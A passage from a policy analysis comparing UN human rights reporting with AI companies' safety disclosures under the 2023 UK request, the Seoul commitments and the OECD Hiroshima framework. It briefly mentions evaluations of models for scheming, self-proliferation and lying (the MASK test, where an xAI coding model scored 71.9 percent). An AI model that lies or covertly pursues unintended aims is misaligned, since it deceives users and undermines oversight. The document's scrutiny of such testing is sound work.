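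A reply counts as "substantive" here if it did more than acknowledge receipt. A flat denial presumably qualifies, so Russia's answers about its troops might well have counted. The share of letters that produced new, checkable facts is unknown but probably well below 46 percent.

Figures for individual recipients are more informative. The UN Human Rights Council's *Communications sent by the special procedures of the Human Rights Council* (2025) covers letters sent from December 2024 to February 2025 and replies received by the end of April.

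| Recipient | Letters | Letters with a substantive reply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 | 0 |
| Israel | 8 | 0 |
| Thailand | 6 | 0 |
| China | 4 | 4 |
| Italy | 4 | 1 |
| Russia | 4 | 0 |
| Morocco | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 |
| All states | 144 | 53 |
| Businesses | 23 | 6 |

The total for all states is the sum of the figures in the UN's country table. The UN's text gives 56 replies, so the rate was 37 or 39 percent, depending on which count is used. The rate should rise a little as late answers come in, since a government that received its letter on the last day of February had only two months to reply.

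The United States answered none of its ten letters, which neither a lack of staff nor inexperience with the procedure can explain. The pattern continued in 2025, when the United States and Israel received the most letters and gave no substantive reply to any, according to *Human Rights Council members among least cooperative with UN experts*, a review by the Geneva-based advocacy group ISHR. Routine reporting seems to depend a good deal on capacity, but replies to letters about alleged abuses depend more on whether a government wants to answer, a difference Downs and colleagues would have predicted.

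A high response rate is also weak evidence of openness. China answered all four of its letters, but ISHR counted 21 requests by UN experts to visit the country that were still awaiting confirmation in March 2026. Iran has replied to 65 percent of the letters involving the expert assigned to it since 2006, compared with 3 percent for the corresponding expert on Russia, whose post is much newer.

Companies had a worse record than states. Six of the 23 businesses (26 percent) replied with substance. They were a Thai mining company and its Australian owner, a metal refiner, an industry body for jewellers and two parts of the French bank BNP Paribas. None of the six oil and refinery companies on the list gave a substantive reply. Companies may do better over a longer period, but the UN's figure for its expert group on business, a 47 percent reply rate since 2006, cannot confirm this because it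 combines letters to companies with letters to governments. People who compile scorecards for AI companies also have to decide how to count those that do not reply.

### Does repeated questioning change conduct?

Most of the evidence that regular reviews improve how states treat people comes from the political scientists Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons. *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019) uses the reports that states sent to the Committee against Torture to examine whether states that went through more reviews went on to treat detainees better. Their 2018 study asked a similar question about women's rights. States that took part more often had less torture and ill-treatment in the 2019 study and less discrimination against women in the 2018 one. The association builds up over successive reviews.

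They think that the reviews work mainly through domestic politics. A review gives campaigners, journalists and members of parliament an official record to use, and a government may find criticism in its own country's newspapers harder to ignore than a committee in Geneva.

Reporting and better conduct may have a common cause, since a government that already means to reduce torture may be happy to report on it. Creamer and Simmons reply to this objection that states that report start out no better at respecting rights than states that don't. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, in which only well-behaved states report.

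Comparing countries with the same starting record does not rule out the possibility that a country begins reporting just as it begins to reform for other reasons. Suppose that two countries both score 40 out of 100 on the treatment of prisoners. One then elects a reforming government, which retrains the police and starts sending reports to the committee. Ten years later that country scores 60 and the other still scores 40, but the reports may have contributed nothing to the improvement. Researchers can adjust for wealth, democracy and many other measurable factors, but a government's intentions are much harder to measure, and nobody has assigned reviews to states at random.

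Errors in the rights data could have the opposite effect. The political scientist Christopher Fariss has argued, about human rights data generally, that watchdogs have become better at finding abuse and quicker to condemn it. If they also monitor states under regular review more closely, the published record could understate how much those states have improved.

In their 2020 article, Creamer and Simmons describe four ways reviews might produce these results: officials absorb the committee's standards, ministries learn to collect data, domestic groups mobilise, and courts and other legal bodies draw on the committees' views. They find that reports have become more thorough, more candid and more relevant to the treaties, but say they do not causally test each route. Part of their evidence on quality comes from states that kept reporting to the Committee against Torture, and average quality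 can rise when evasive governments stop reporting.

Other researchers are less hopeful. The law professor Oona Hathaway and the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton have both argued that human rights treaties achieved little, partly because enforcement was weak. Together, the studies make it reasonable to believe that repeated review helps somewhat, but leave considerable doubt about how much.

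### What might make the answers better

Repeated questions are harder to deflect with vague answers, and they give slow respondents time to learn. Reporting improved in a similar way under a 2010 American law that requires companies to disclose whether their minerals come from mines that armed groups control in and around the Congo. The first reports were nearly useless because most companies said they could not tell who controlled the mines. Some companies then began to trace their supplies, and outside auditors learned to certify sources as conflict-free. Creamer and Simmons cite the case as a reason to improve such systems rather than abandon them. The case is encouraging for anyone who wants information from companies, but the law made disclosure mandatory, and the companies had more to fear than embarrassment.

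Named questioners may help because they keep records and remember earlier exchanges. A country rapporteur who asked about pre-trial detention five years ago can ask what has happened since. But the benefit depends on the person. By 2000, almost half of the elected committee members had been government employees, and critics have complained of superficial questions and ritual comments. No study cited here separates the effect of having a rapporteur from the effect of the rest of the procedure.

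Groups outside government send the committees their own accounts, known as shadow reports, which often contain facts that the official reports leave out. These serve some of the same purpose as the air filters that detected the ruthenium cloud. A delegation has to be more careful about claiming there were no deaths in custody if the committee already has a list of names. Creamer and Simmons document a growing number of these reports and more local groups writing them. Anthropologist Sally Engle Merry found that women's organisations used one committee's conclusions to press governments to act against violence. But such groups are strongest where governments allow them to work, and governments that tolerate criticism may have answered more honestly anyway.

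Publication gives domestic groups something to quote, and courts sometimes cite the committees' findings. Researchers have linked committee recommendations to the release of prisoners in Egypt and the disbanding of armed civilian groups in Colombia, but have also listed recommendations that governments flagrantly ignored. The UN publishes the experts' letters too, and more than half receive no substantive reply, so publication alone does not guarantee an answer. It might still improve the replies that do come, but there is no comparable set of unpublished letters to test this against.

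The evidence for each of these features is therefore much weaker than the evidence for repeated review as a whole. Several of them also spread in the same period, which makes their effects hard to separate, as with the oil tankers. The committees began to publish conclusions on individual countries in the 1990s, and the UN human rights office, founded in 1993, went on to train officials and help outside groups take part. The newer practice of sending questions before the report may be easier to study because the committees adopted it at different times. Researchers could compare the same governments' answers to two committees in the same year, only one of which had sent its questions in advance.

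## The British request to AI companies in 2023 and the Seoul commitments

In September 2023 the British government asked seven leading AI companies to outline their safety policies before it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in early November. Unlike states that report to the UN's human rights committees, which have joined a treaty, the companies had no legal duty to answer. They also faced no penalty from the government for not answering, but all seven did answer. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish fuller documents, but their record of keeping that promise is much more mixed.

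### Nine areas, four to eight weeks

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas that the companies had to cover:

1. responsible capability scaling, which is a plan for managing risk as models become more capable
2. model evaluations and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses
3. model reporting and information sharing
4. security controls, including protection for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
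5. a reporting structure for vulnerabilities that outsiders find
6. identifiers of AI-generated material
7. research on the risks of AI
8. prevention and monitoring of misuse
9. controls and audits of the data used in training

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their answers on Friday 27 October, five days before the summit opened. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* says only that Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan had made the request "last month", so the companies had roughly four to eight weeks to respond.

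The seventh company, the chatbot start-up Inflection AI, was not among the six in the announcement, but the government later added its policy to the page, apparently by the time the summit began. It is unclear whether Inflection answered late or the government asked it late. Either way, the response rate was 86 percent on the day of the announcement and soon reached 100 percent.

Several features of the request made companies likely to answer. The government sent it to a short list of known companies, set a fixed date and accused nobody. It collected the answers on one web page, so a company that did not answer would have stood out just before a summit about its own industry. Answering probably also took little work, since several of the companies had made related promises to the White House in July and already had some of the material.

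### How outsiders scored the answers

The government also published 42 suggested practices under the nine headings on the day the answers came out. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored the six companies against these practices in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. Their group of 15 included academics, regulation experts and technical researchers, and published through the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. For each practice, a company received 2 points if its answer met the standard, 1 if it perhaps did and 0 if it did not, for a maximum of 84. At least two people assigned or checked each score.

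| Company | Score | Grade | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Training data: it seems to have read the question as being about users' data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Capability scaling: its policy was still in preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Capability scaling: it pointed to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Capability scaling: its policy was unpublished |
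| Amazon | 58% | E | Reporting: no mention of model cards or commitment to outside audits |
| Meta | 48% | F | Security of model weights, and monitoring of misuse |

The scoring does not quite support the reviewers' conclusion that no company met more than 82 percent of the practices. Anthropic's 82 percent corresponds to 69 points, which it could have earned by clearly meeting 34 practices and perhaps meeting one more, or by clearly meeting only 27 and perhaps meeting the other 15. It therefore clearly met between 64 and 81 percent of the practices.

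The reviewers also held the companies to a stricter standard than the government had. They called the 42 practices "best practice", whereas officials said that best practices for frontier AI did not yet exist and that companies did not have to adopt the list. The list came out on the same day as the answers, and if the companies had not seen it beforehand, some lost points only because nobody had asked them about a particular practice. One follow-up question could have cleared up Anthropic's apparent misreading of the question about data. UN human rights committees ask delegations such questions in Geneva, but the British procedure had no step for them.

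How the companies did on each practice is more informative than their ranking. All six met the practice of conducting safety research, which the reviewers took as a sign that the practice was worded too broadly. None met the practices of letting outsiders examine their training data or preparing to withdraw a model quickly in a worst case. None did particularly well on sharing information with governments. On capability scaling, the first of the nine areas, only Anthropic had a finished policy. Downs and colleagues would have expected this split between easy and demanding questions.

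### What the questions left out

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of smarter-than-human AI, thought most of the questions were reasonable but some topics were "glaringly missing". His main example, in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, was independent risk assessment. He proposed that a panel of actuaries estimate how much danger each company's work posed, so that the public would not have to rely on the companies' own assurances that they were being careful enough.

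Soares also wanted limits on computing power, monitoring of advanced chips, a halt to chip improvements, and a plan for what to do if tests showed that the companies could not continue safely. These are tasks for governments, and a questionnaire to companies could hardly have achieved them. He favours an indefinite pause on progress towards smarter-than-human AI and would have given every company an F, so no answer was likely to satisfy him.

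His point about independent assessment doesn't depend on those views. The government asked companies for their policies in all nine areas, and a company could answer in full without disclosing any test results. The government could have asked which dangerous abilities each company had tested for in its latest model, what it had found and who had checked the work.

Matthew Gray, who read the answers more closely for the same article, found them hard to compare. One company offered outsiders at most $15,000 for reporting a flaw and another offered $20,000, and he could not say whether the difference mattered. He thought judging the companies properly would require looking at their track records. Gray and Soares disagreed about whether Anthropic's answer was better than OpenAI's, but both put Amazon fifth and Meta last, as the Cambridge-based group had.

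### The promise made at Seoul

On 21 May 2024 Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The seven companies that received the 2023 request all signed, along with Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and NVIDIA had also joined by 7 February 2025, bringing the total to twenty.

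The commitments are voluntary. They are not politically binding in the sense of the Vienna Document either, because companies made them rather than governments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy database AGORA, required each company to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit. France held that summit in February 2025, so the companies had almost nine months.

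They also agreed on much of what a framework should contain. A company has to assess the risks of its frontier models, including before release. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explains how it chose them. It describes the safeguards that will keep risk below the thresholds, and what it will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard is good enough, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

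Under Paragraph VII, companies are to be open about how they carry out these steps, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share more detailed information with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". This arrangement is sensible because a full public account might help an attacker or a rival, but the company decides what is too sensitive to publish, whom it trusts and what is appropriate.

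The text defines a home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters. Britain began the process but is not the home government of any of the twenty signatories. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American. British officials can still receive information if a company chooses to treat them as a trusted actor. Paragraph VIII adds that companies will explain how, "if at all", outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing their models.

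Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said the commitments would ensure "transparency and accountability", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The text of the commitments makes nobody responsible for collecting the frameworks, judging them or pursuing a company that publishes nothing, and outside groups took on that work.

### Who published

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023 and keeps a list of them, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A copy from around the deadline lists eleven policies, one of them a draft, and a copy from December 2025 lists twelve.

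| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Framework published by about the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Published late | NVIDIA (by March 2025), xAI (draft in February 2025, finished version in August) |
| Related document only | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| No framework by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

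The response rate was therefore 50 percent around the deadline, excluding xAI's draft, and 60 percent by the end of 2025. A study of the frameworks that mentions events from February 2026 still lists the same six companies as having published nothing.

xAI set itself a new date of 10 May 2025 for the finished version and missed that too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. The document that xAI (2025) eventually published is dated 20 August, 191 days after the deadline.

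The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, found lower compliance when it checked whether each of the original sixteen signatories had fulfilled every part of the commitment. Nine days after the deadline, it judged that ten had not, including Meta, which had published a framework. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-minus.

The promise probably led to some of these documents. When METR first compared such policies, in August 2024, it had three to study, and half a year later there were eight more. A fixed date and a public list of names seem to have prompted companies that were already inclined to publish. They had no visible effect on the remaining six signatories, and the commitments don't provide for a reminder.

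Some of those six may consider that they no longer build frontier models and that the commitments therefore do not apply to them. A company that takes this view could easily say so. Mistral, the leading European developer, has less reason to take it. It came last in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong action on AI risk. Mistral told the news site Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt, since their customers build in the safety controls they need. That complaint may be fair, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published a document it promised in 2024.

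### What the frameworks contain

The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records which elements each of the twelve policies includes. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. They differ on the parts that would constrain a company most. The Seoul text calls for thresholds and for a commitment to stop if safeguards fail, so METR's findings can be turned into a rough test of whether each of the twenty signatories has met the commitments in substance.

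| Test, as of December 2025 | Companies that pass | Share of 20 signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | 12 | 60% |
| The framework sets capability thresholds | 9 | 45% |
| It also sets conditions for halting both development and release | 6 | 30% |

The six companies are Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The test is lenient because METR recorded only whether an element was present, not its quality.

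Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the wording much more closely in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, and scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0 percent on a criterion it did not mention, 25 percent for partial treatment and 100 percent for full and exemplary treatment, with wording such as "we may consider" scoring lower than "we will".

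Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 percent, and Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. No company had a real process for discovering kinds of risk it had not already listed. All scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept, because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without any measure. Seven of the twelve frameworks did not mention internal audit.

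Stelling and colleagues describe their standard as aspirational, and it may be unfair to compare a field a few years old with one that has had decades to learn from accidents. They therefore also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion. Suppose that one company scores 75 percent on audits and 10 percent on thresholds, and another scores 25 and 50. Their averages are about 43 and 38 percent, but a company that copied the better provision on each would average about 63. For the real frameworks, the combined score was 54 percent, three times the median. By this measure, the typical company could have promised far more by copying provisions that already existed.

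There are reasons not to rely on the exact figures. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which ranked third. They also rank Meta just above Google DeepMind, while another scorecard that covers more than the frameworks gives Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Anthropic's drop from 82 percent in 2023 to 34 percent here does not show that it got worse, because the two groups graded different documents against different standards.

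Stelling and colleagues point out a larger limitation, which is that a careless company with a detailed document would outscore a careful company with a thin one. Outsiders can't tell the two apart without an independent audit. They think the current frameworks are more useful to companies as internal tools than to outsiders trying to hold those companies accountable.

### Models released before their reports

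The signatories also committed to publicly report their models' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. Developers usually do this in a model card or system card, which also describes safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without one. In an April statement to Fortune (2025), Google did not say whether the British or American safety institutes had tested the model.

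Google published a short card 22 days after the release. According to TIME, the company added details of specific safety tests on 28 April, 34 days after the release, and mentioned outside testers without naming them. A Google manager had said that the release was "experimental" and that a card would come with the final product, but the company had opened the model to all its free users days before she said this.

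On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter that the campaign group PauseAI published. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for future reports, and to name the testers. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the company's reply that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that testers including Britain's AI Security Institute had checked the model.

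Google's position has some support in the wording of the Seoul text, which commits companies to assess a model before releasing it but sets no date for reporting the results. The parliamentarians had a stronger argument about the testers, because paragraph VIII commits a company to explain how outsiders are involved, and Google had not done so.

Under pressure, Google told TIME that three of its outside testers were Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said that it had given the model to the British institute only after release, so the institute's tests cannot have influenced the decision to release it. This was one of the few substantive answers in the record, because it contained new facts that the named organisations could confirm or deny. Google gave it 157 days after the release, in reply to journalists and an open letter rather than through any procedure agreed at Seoul.

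OpenAI avoided the question differently. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's own reasoning models did better on many tests. This reading is defensible, since the Seoul definition covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". But OpenAI was deciding for itself whether its duty to report applied, as Russia did when it denied that its troop movements were unusual. OpenAI did treat its Deep Research tool as needing a report, but published the report 22 days after launch.

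xAI gave the least. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no report and did not answer questions about whether there would be one, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, denied that the company had skipped testing and said it had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. The critic who wrote *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes that the company's first model card came out with its finished framework in August. TIME was still reporting on 29 August that Grok 4 had no safety report.

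### Promises precise enough to break

xAI's framework did contain something that most of the others lacked, a number. The company would not release a model that lied in half or more of its answers on MASK, a test of whether a model lies. The critic of the framework objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic risks that the limit was supposed to control.

A week after publishing the limit, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a score of 71.9 percent. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for The Midas Project, Gallagher reports that xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. She replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with a model that acts on its own, as coding models do.

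Stelling and colleagues note a similar earlier case, in which xAI's draft of February 2025 set specific capability thresholds, Grok 4 exceeded them on hacking tests in July, and the final version in August omitted them. Outsiders could identify both problems only because xAI had written down figures. A company that promises to keep risk "acceptable" cannot be caught this way, so public scrutiny of broken promises gives companies a reason to write vague ones.

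Even fairly detailed wording leaves room for dispute. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that, under OpenAI's framework, this classification required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard, but called the framework's wording ambiguous. It said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, an ability OpenAI had no robust way of measuring. Two outside analysts found the wording quite clear, but nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

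### Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023 and scored highest in all three comparisons above that graded companies. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, if a model reached a stated level of capability, the company had to put specified safeguards in place or pause. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding that they had those capabilities could have forced a very costly slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure.

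Karnofsky's argument applies beyond one company. If a company must stop when a threshold is crossed, its staff have a strong motive to read an ambiguous result near the threshold as a pass. A firm promise about conduct can therefore make the accompanying disclosures less accurate, much as the threat of a WTO case can make a government's replies less frank. Companies could keep the promise and use an independent tester, who would have less reason to want a pass. This is another argument for the assessments that Soares found missing from the 2023 request.

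The Seoul text is ambiguous about whether companies may make such a change. It allows their approaches to "evolve" if they publish the changes and their reasons, and Anthropic did give reasons. But it also commits companies not to develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be kept below the thresholds, and a policy without a pause commitment is hard to reconcile with that. Because no one rules on compliance, Anthropic did not have to show that the new version of its policy still met its 2024 commitment.

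Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause. The reviewers include several prominent advocates of stronger controls, and whether a commitment has been "weakened" is a matter of judgment. Still, these are four of the six companies that had conditions for halting both development and release in December 2025, so the 30 percent in the table above is probably now too high.

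The law has begun to require such documents, and a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to publish on time but also to promise little. xAI had been half a year late with its voluntary framework, but it had a version dated 30 December 2025 that it said complied with California's new transparency law, and it issued another in June 2026. Anthropic wrote a separate document for the California law. Gallagher describes it as significantly thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Stelling and colleagues also judged the voluntary policy more comprehensive.

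Stelling and colleagues found that several companies had revised their frameworks without recording what had changed or why, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a revision corrected a mistake or weakened a commitment. A future version of the Seoul text could include a request that each company keep every earlier version of its framework online, mark the commitments it has removed and give notice before a change takes effect. None of these steps would require a company to reveal a commercial secret.

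## The OECD's Hiroshima reporting framework

The Seoul commitments put nobody in charge of collecting the companies' documents. In a parallel effort by the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collects the submissions. The OECD is an intergovernmental body in Paris whose members are mostly rich democracies. Since February 2025 it has run a standing, voluntary questionnaire about how organisations manage the risks of AI. It publishes each set of answers in full under the respondent's name, but neither checks nor endorses them.

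### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, and by December their governments had adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code is non-binding and recommends 11 actions, including finding and reducing risks, reporting on them publicly and marking AI-generated content. At first, outsiders had no regular way to learn whether a company that welcomed the code was following it. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, the G7 governments committed to monitoring how companies applied the code and asked the OECD to develop a method.

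The OECD tested a draft of the framework with 20 organisations from ten countries between 9 July and 6 September 2024, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The testers included global technology companies, start-ups, research institutes and firms that audit AI systems. After the pilot, the G7 planned to reduce overlap with other reporting schemes, build an online form and create a brand for participants.

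The final version opened on 7 February 2025. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* contains 39 questions under seven themes:

1. identifying and evaluating risks
2. managing risks and keeping information secure
3. public reporting on AI systems
4. internal governance and the handling of incidents
5. labelling AI-generated content and telling users when they are dealing with AI
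6. research on safety and on risks to society
7. "advancing human and global interests"

Much of this overlaps with the British request of 2023. The last theme has no British counterpart, and its four questions are about companies' socially beneficial work, such as courses in digital literacy, rather than risks.

### What the rules require

AI developers and deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use) may respond to the framework. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from two Washington policy organisations, states that a respondent must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China appears to meet none of these conditions, so Zhipu AI, which signed the Seoul commitments, probably could not take part.

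The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* also requires respondents to answer every question, attest that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, and report again at least every 12 months. OECD staff check that the respondent is eligible, that no answer is blank and that the links work. They do not assess the substance of the answers, so they accept a working link to the company's own website as an answer.

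These rules include an escalation step. The OECD may request a complementary submission or non-public supporting material. It may also remove an organisation from its page of participants for ignoring a request for a complementary submission, failing to report for over a year, giving false information or acting against its own report. A removed company would lose little more than a logo on a web page, but the Seoul text includes no such penalty. The OECD would have to learn about a false statement from somebody else, because it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before publication, according to the notice above its list of reports. The notice also tells respondents to leave out anything confidential.

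### Who reported

Unlike the British request, the OECD's invitation is open to every eligible organisation, so anyone calculating a response rate must first decide which organisations to count.

One such group is the 13 companies that pledged at the launch to take part. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and seven Japanese companies. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* names the 19 organisations in the first publication in April 2025, which include all of the 13 except Amazon. Amazon's report is dated 31 October 2025, 199 days after the 15 April deadline. The response rate among the 13 was 92 percent at first and 100 percent by November.

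| Stage | Reports |
|---|---|
| First publication, April 2025 | 19 |
| Covered by the OECD's analysis, September 2025 | 20 |
| Late November 2025 | 24 |
| First round as the OECD now counts it, to the end of 2025 | 25 |
| New reports published on 2 October 2026 | 31 |
| All new reports in 2026, to late November | 35 |

The twenty Seoul signatories are a harder test because they include companies that had promised the OECD nothing. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in 2025, and Cohere joined them in 2026, bringing the total to 30 percent of signatories. Meta, xAI and Mistral AI are the most prominent frontier developers with no report in either year. All six signatories that reported had also published a safety framework. The OECD therefore obtained an additional document from companies that were already publishing, but none from the six signatories that had published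 no framework by December 2025.

The other respondents vary widely in size and type, and include a preparatory school in South Korea that has reported twice. Bogen and colleagues counted nine Japanese and seven American organisations among the first 24 respondents. Eighteen of the 24 had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten.

### One question, five answers

The first theme, on evaluating risks, is the closest to what outsiders want to know about frontier models. Its third question is how each organisation conducts testing "to evaluate the model's/system's fitness for moving beyond the development stage". The five frontier developers' answers in the first round range from one sentence to several hundred words.

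OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives the most facts. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages and tried successive versions over several months. The report names the American and British AI safety institutes, METR and Apollo Research as outside assessors. It says that in a later model, o1, Apollo tested for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend, and METR tested how well the model worked on its own and on AI research. Those organisations could confirm or deny these claims.

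Google's report of the same title (2025) is longer on this question but much more general. Google says it evaluates its models for offensive hacking, persuasion, harm to children and self-proliferation (the ability to spread copies of themselves). It describes several teams that attack its systems to find weaknesses, but does not say how many people took part or what they found. In reply to a later question, Google says that outside groups, including "a government body", tested Gemini 1.5, but it names none of them. Google submitted the report 24 days after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, and did not name that model's outside testers until August.

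Anthropic's report (2025) answers the question in one sentence, which directs the reader to a section of the company's own website, the Transparency Hub.

| Company | Content of the answer on testing | Outside testers named | Results in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Methods, with figures for GPT-4o | Four | None, but links to its published safety reports |
| Google | Methods and types of risk | None | None |
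| Microsoft | Methods, its internal testing team and a free testing tool | None | None |
| Amazon | Methods | None, though a later answer names two | None, but refers to a published evaluation |
| Anthropic | A pointer to its website | None | None |

OpenAI's facts can be checked, but its answer refers readers to system cards that had already described the testing of GPT-4o and o1. Amazon's report (2025) likewise cites its safety framework and a published evaluation of its model Nova Premier. Google's and Microsoft's descriptions may have included some new details about their teams in April 2025, but they are hard to check and contain little about any particular model. None of the five answers is clearly substantive.

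The question's wording is partly to blame, because a company can satisfy it by describing a procedure. The OECD could instead have asked which outside organisations tested the company's newest model before release, for how many days, for which dangerous abilities and with what result. "We work with independent experts" would then be a clearly incomplete answer.

Some of the other questions are even easier. One is only whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks, and all five companies answered yes. Downs and colleagues' warning about easy commitments applies here.

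### Links in place of answers

Of Anthropic's 39 answers, 33 contain little or nothing beyond links to other pages on its own sites. Anthropic could reasonably defend this, since a company that already keeps such pages up to date gains nothing by retyping them, and a reader who follows the links may well learn more than from Google's paragraphs. But because Anthropic can edit the linked pages, the OECD has no fixed record of what they said in April 2025. Someone who wants to know in 2028 whether the company has lowered its standards will have to find old copies elsewhere.

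Bogen and colleagues found the same habit more widely. About a third of the first 24 respondents used links extensively, and some used them to replace answers rather than to add detail. Larger firms with a lot of published material tended to link, while smaller firms with little to link to answered more directly. Most of the new information in the reports therefore probably comes from organisations that caused little concern.

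Microsoft was the most candid of the five about the limits of testing. It wrote in its report (2025) that many widely used benchmarks do not hold up over time and translate poorly to real-world settings. This admission is useful to buyers who might otherwise trust a high score too much, although the problem applies to the whole field and is not specific to Microsoft.

### What the OECD found

The OECD published its analysis of 20 reports in September 2025. Its press release, OECD (2025), said many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, and that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, particularly for risks to society as a whole. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the analysis, added that developers of highly capable models had set thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Most organisations told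 users when AI was involved, but few had adopted technical tools such as watermarks. Companies that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts, which the public does not see.

These findings are based on self-reports from organizations that volunteered to take part. The OECD had only one round of reports and had not verified them, so it could not show that practices were improving. The firms that reported the most advanced practices may just be the ones with the most staff to write about them.

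The OECD acknowledges that the answers were also sometimes hard to compare, because the respondents ranged from frontier developers to small teams adapting existing models. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’*, a commentary for the regulatory news service MLex, attributed the wide variation partly to the form's lack of structure. Bogen and colleagues found that the 24 reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Most did not clearly separate what the organisation already did from what it planned to do, and few gave figures such as error rates.

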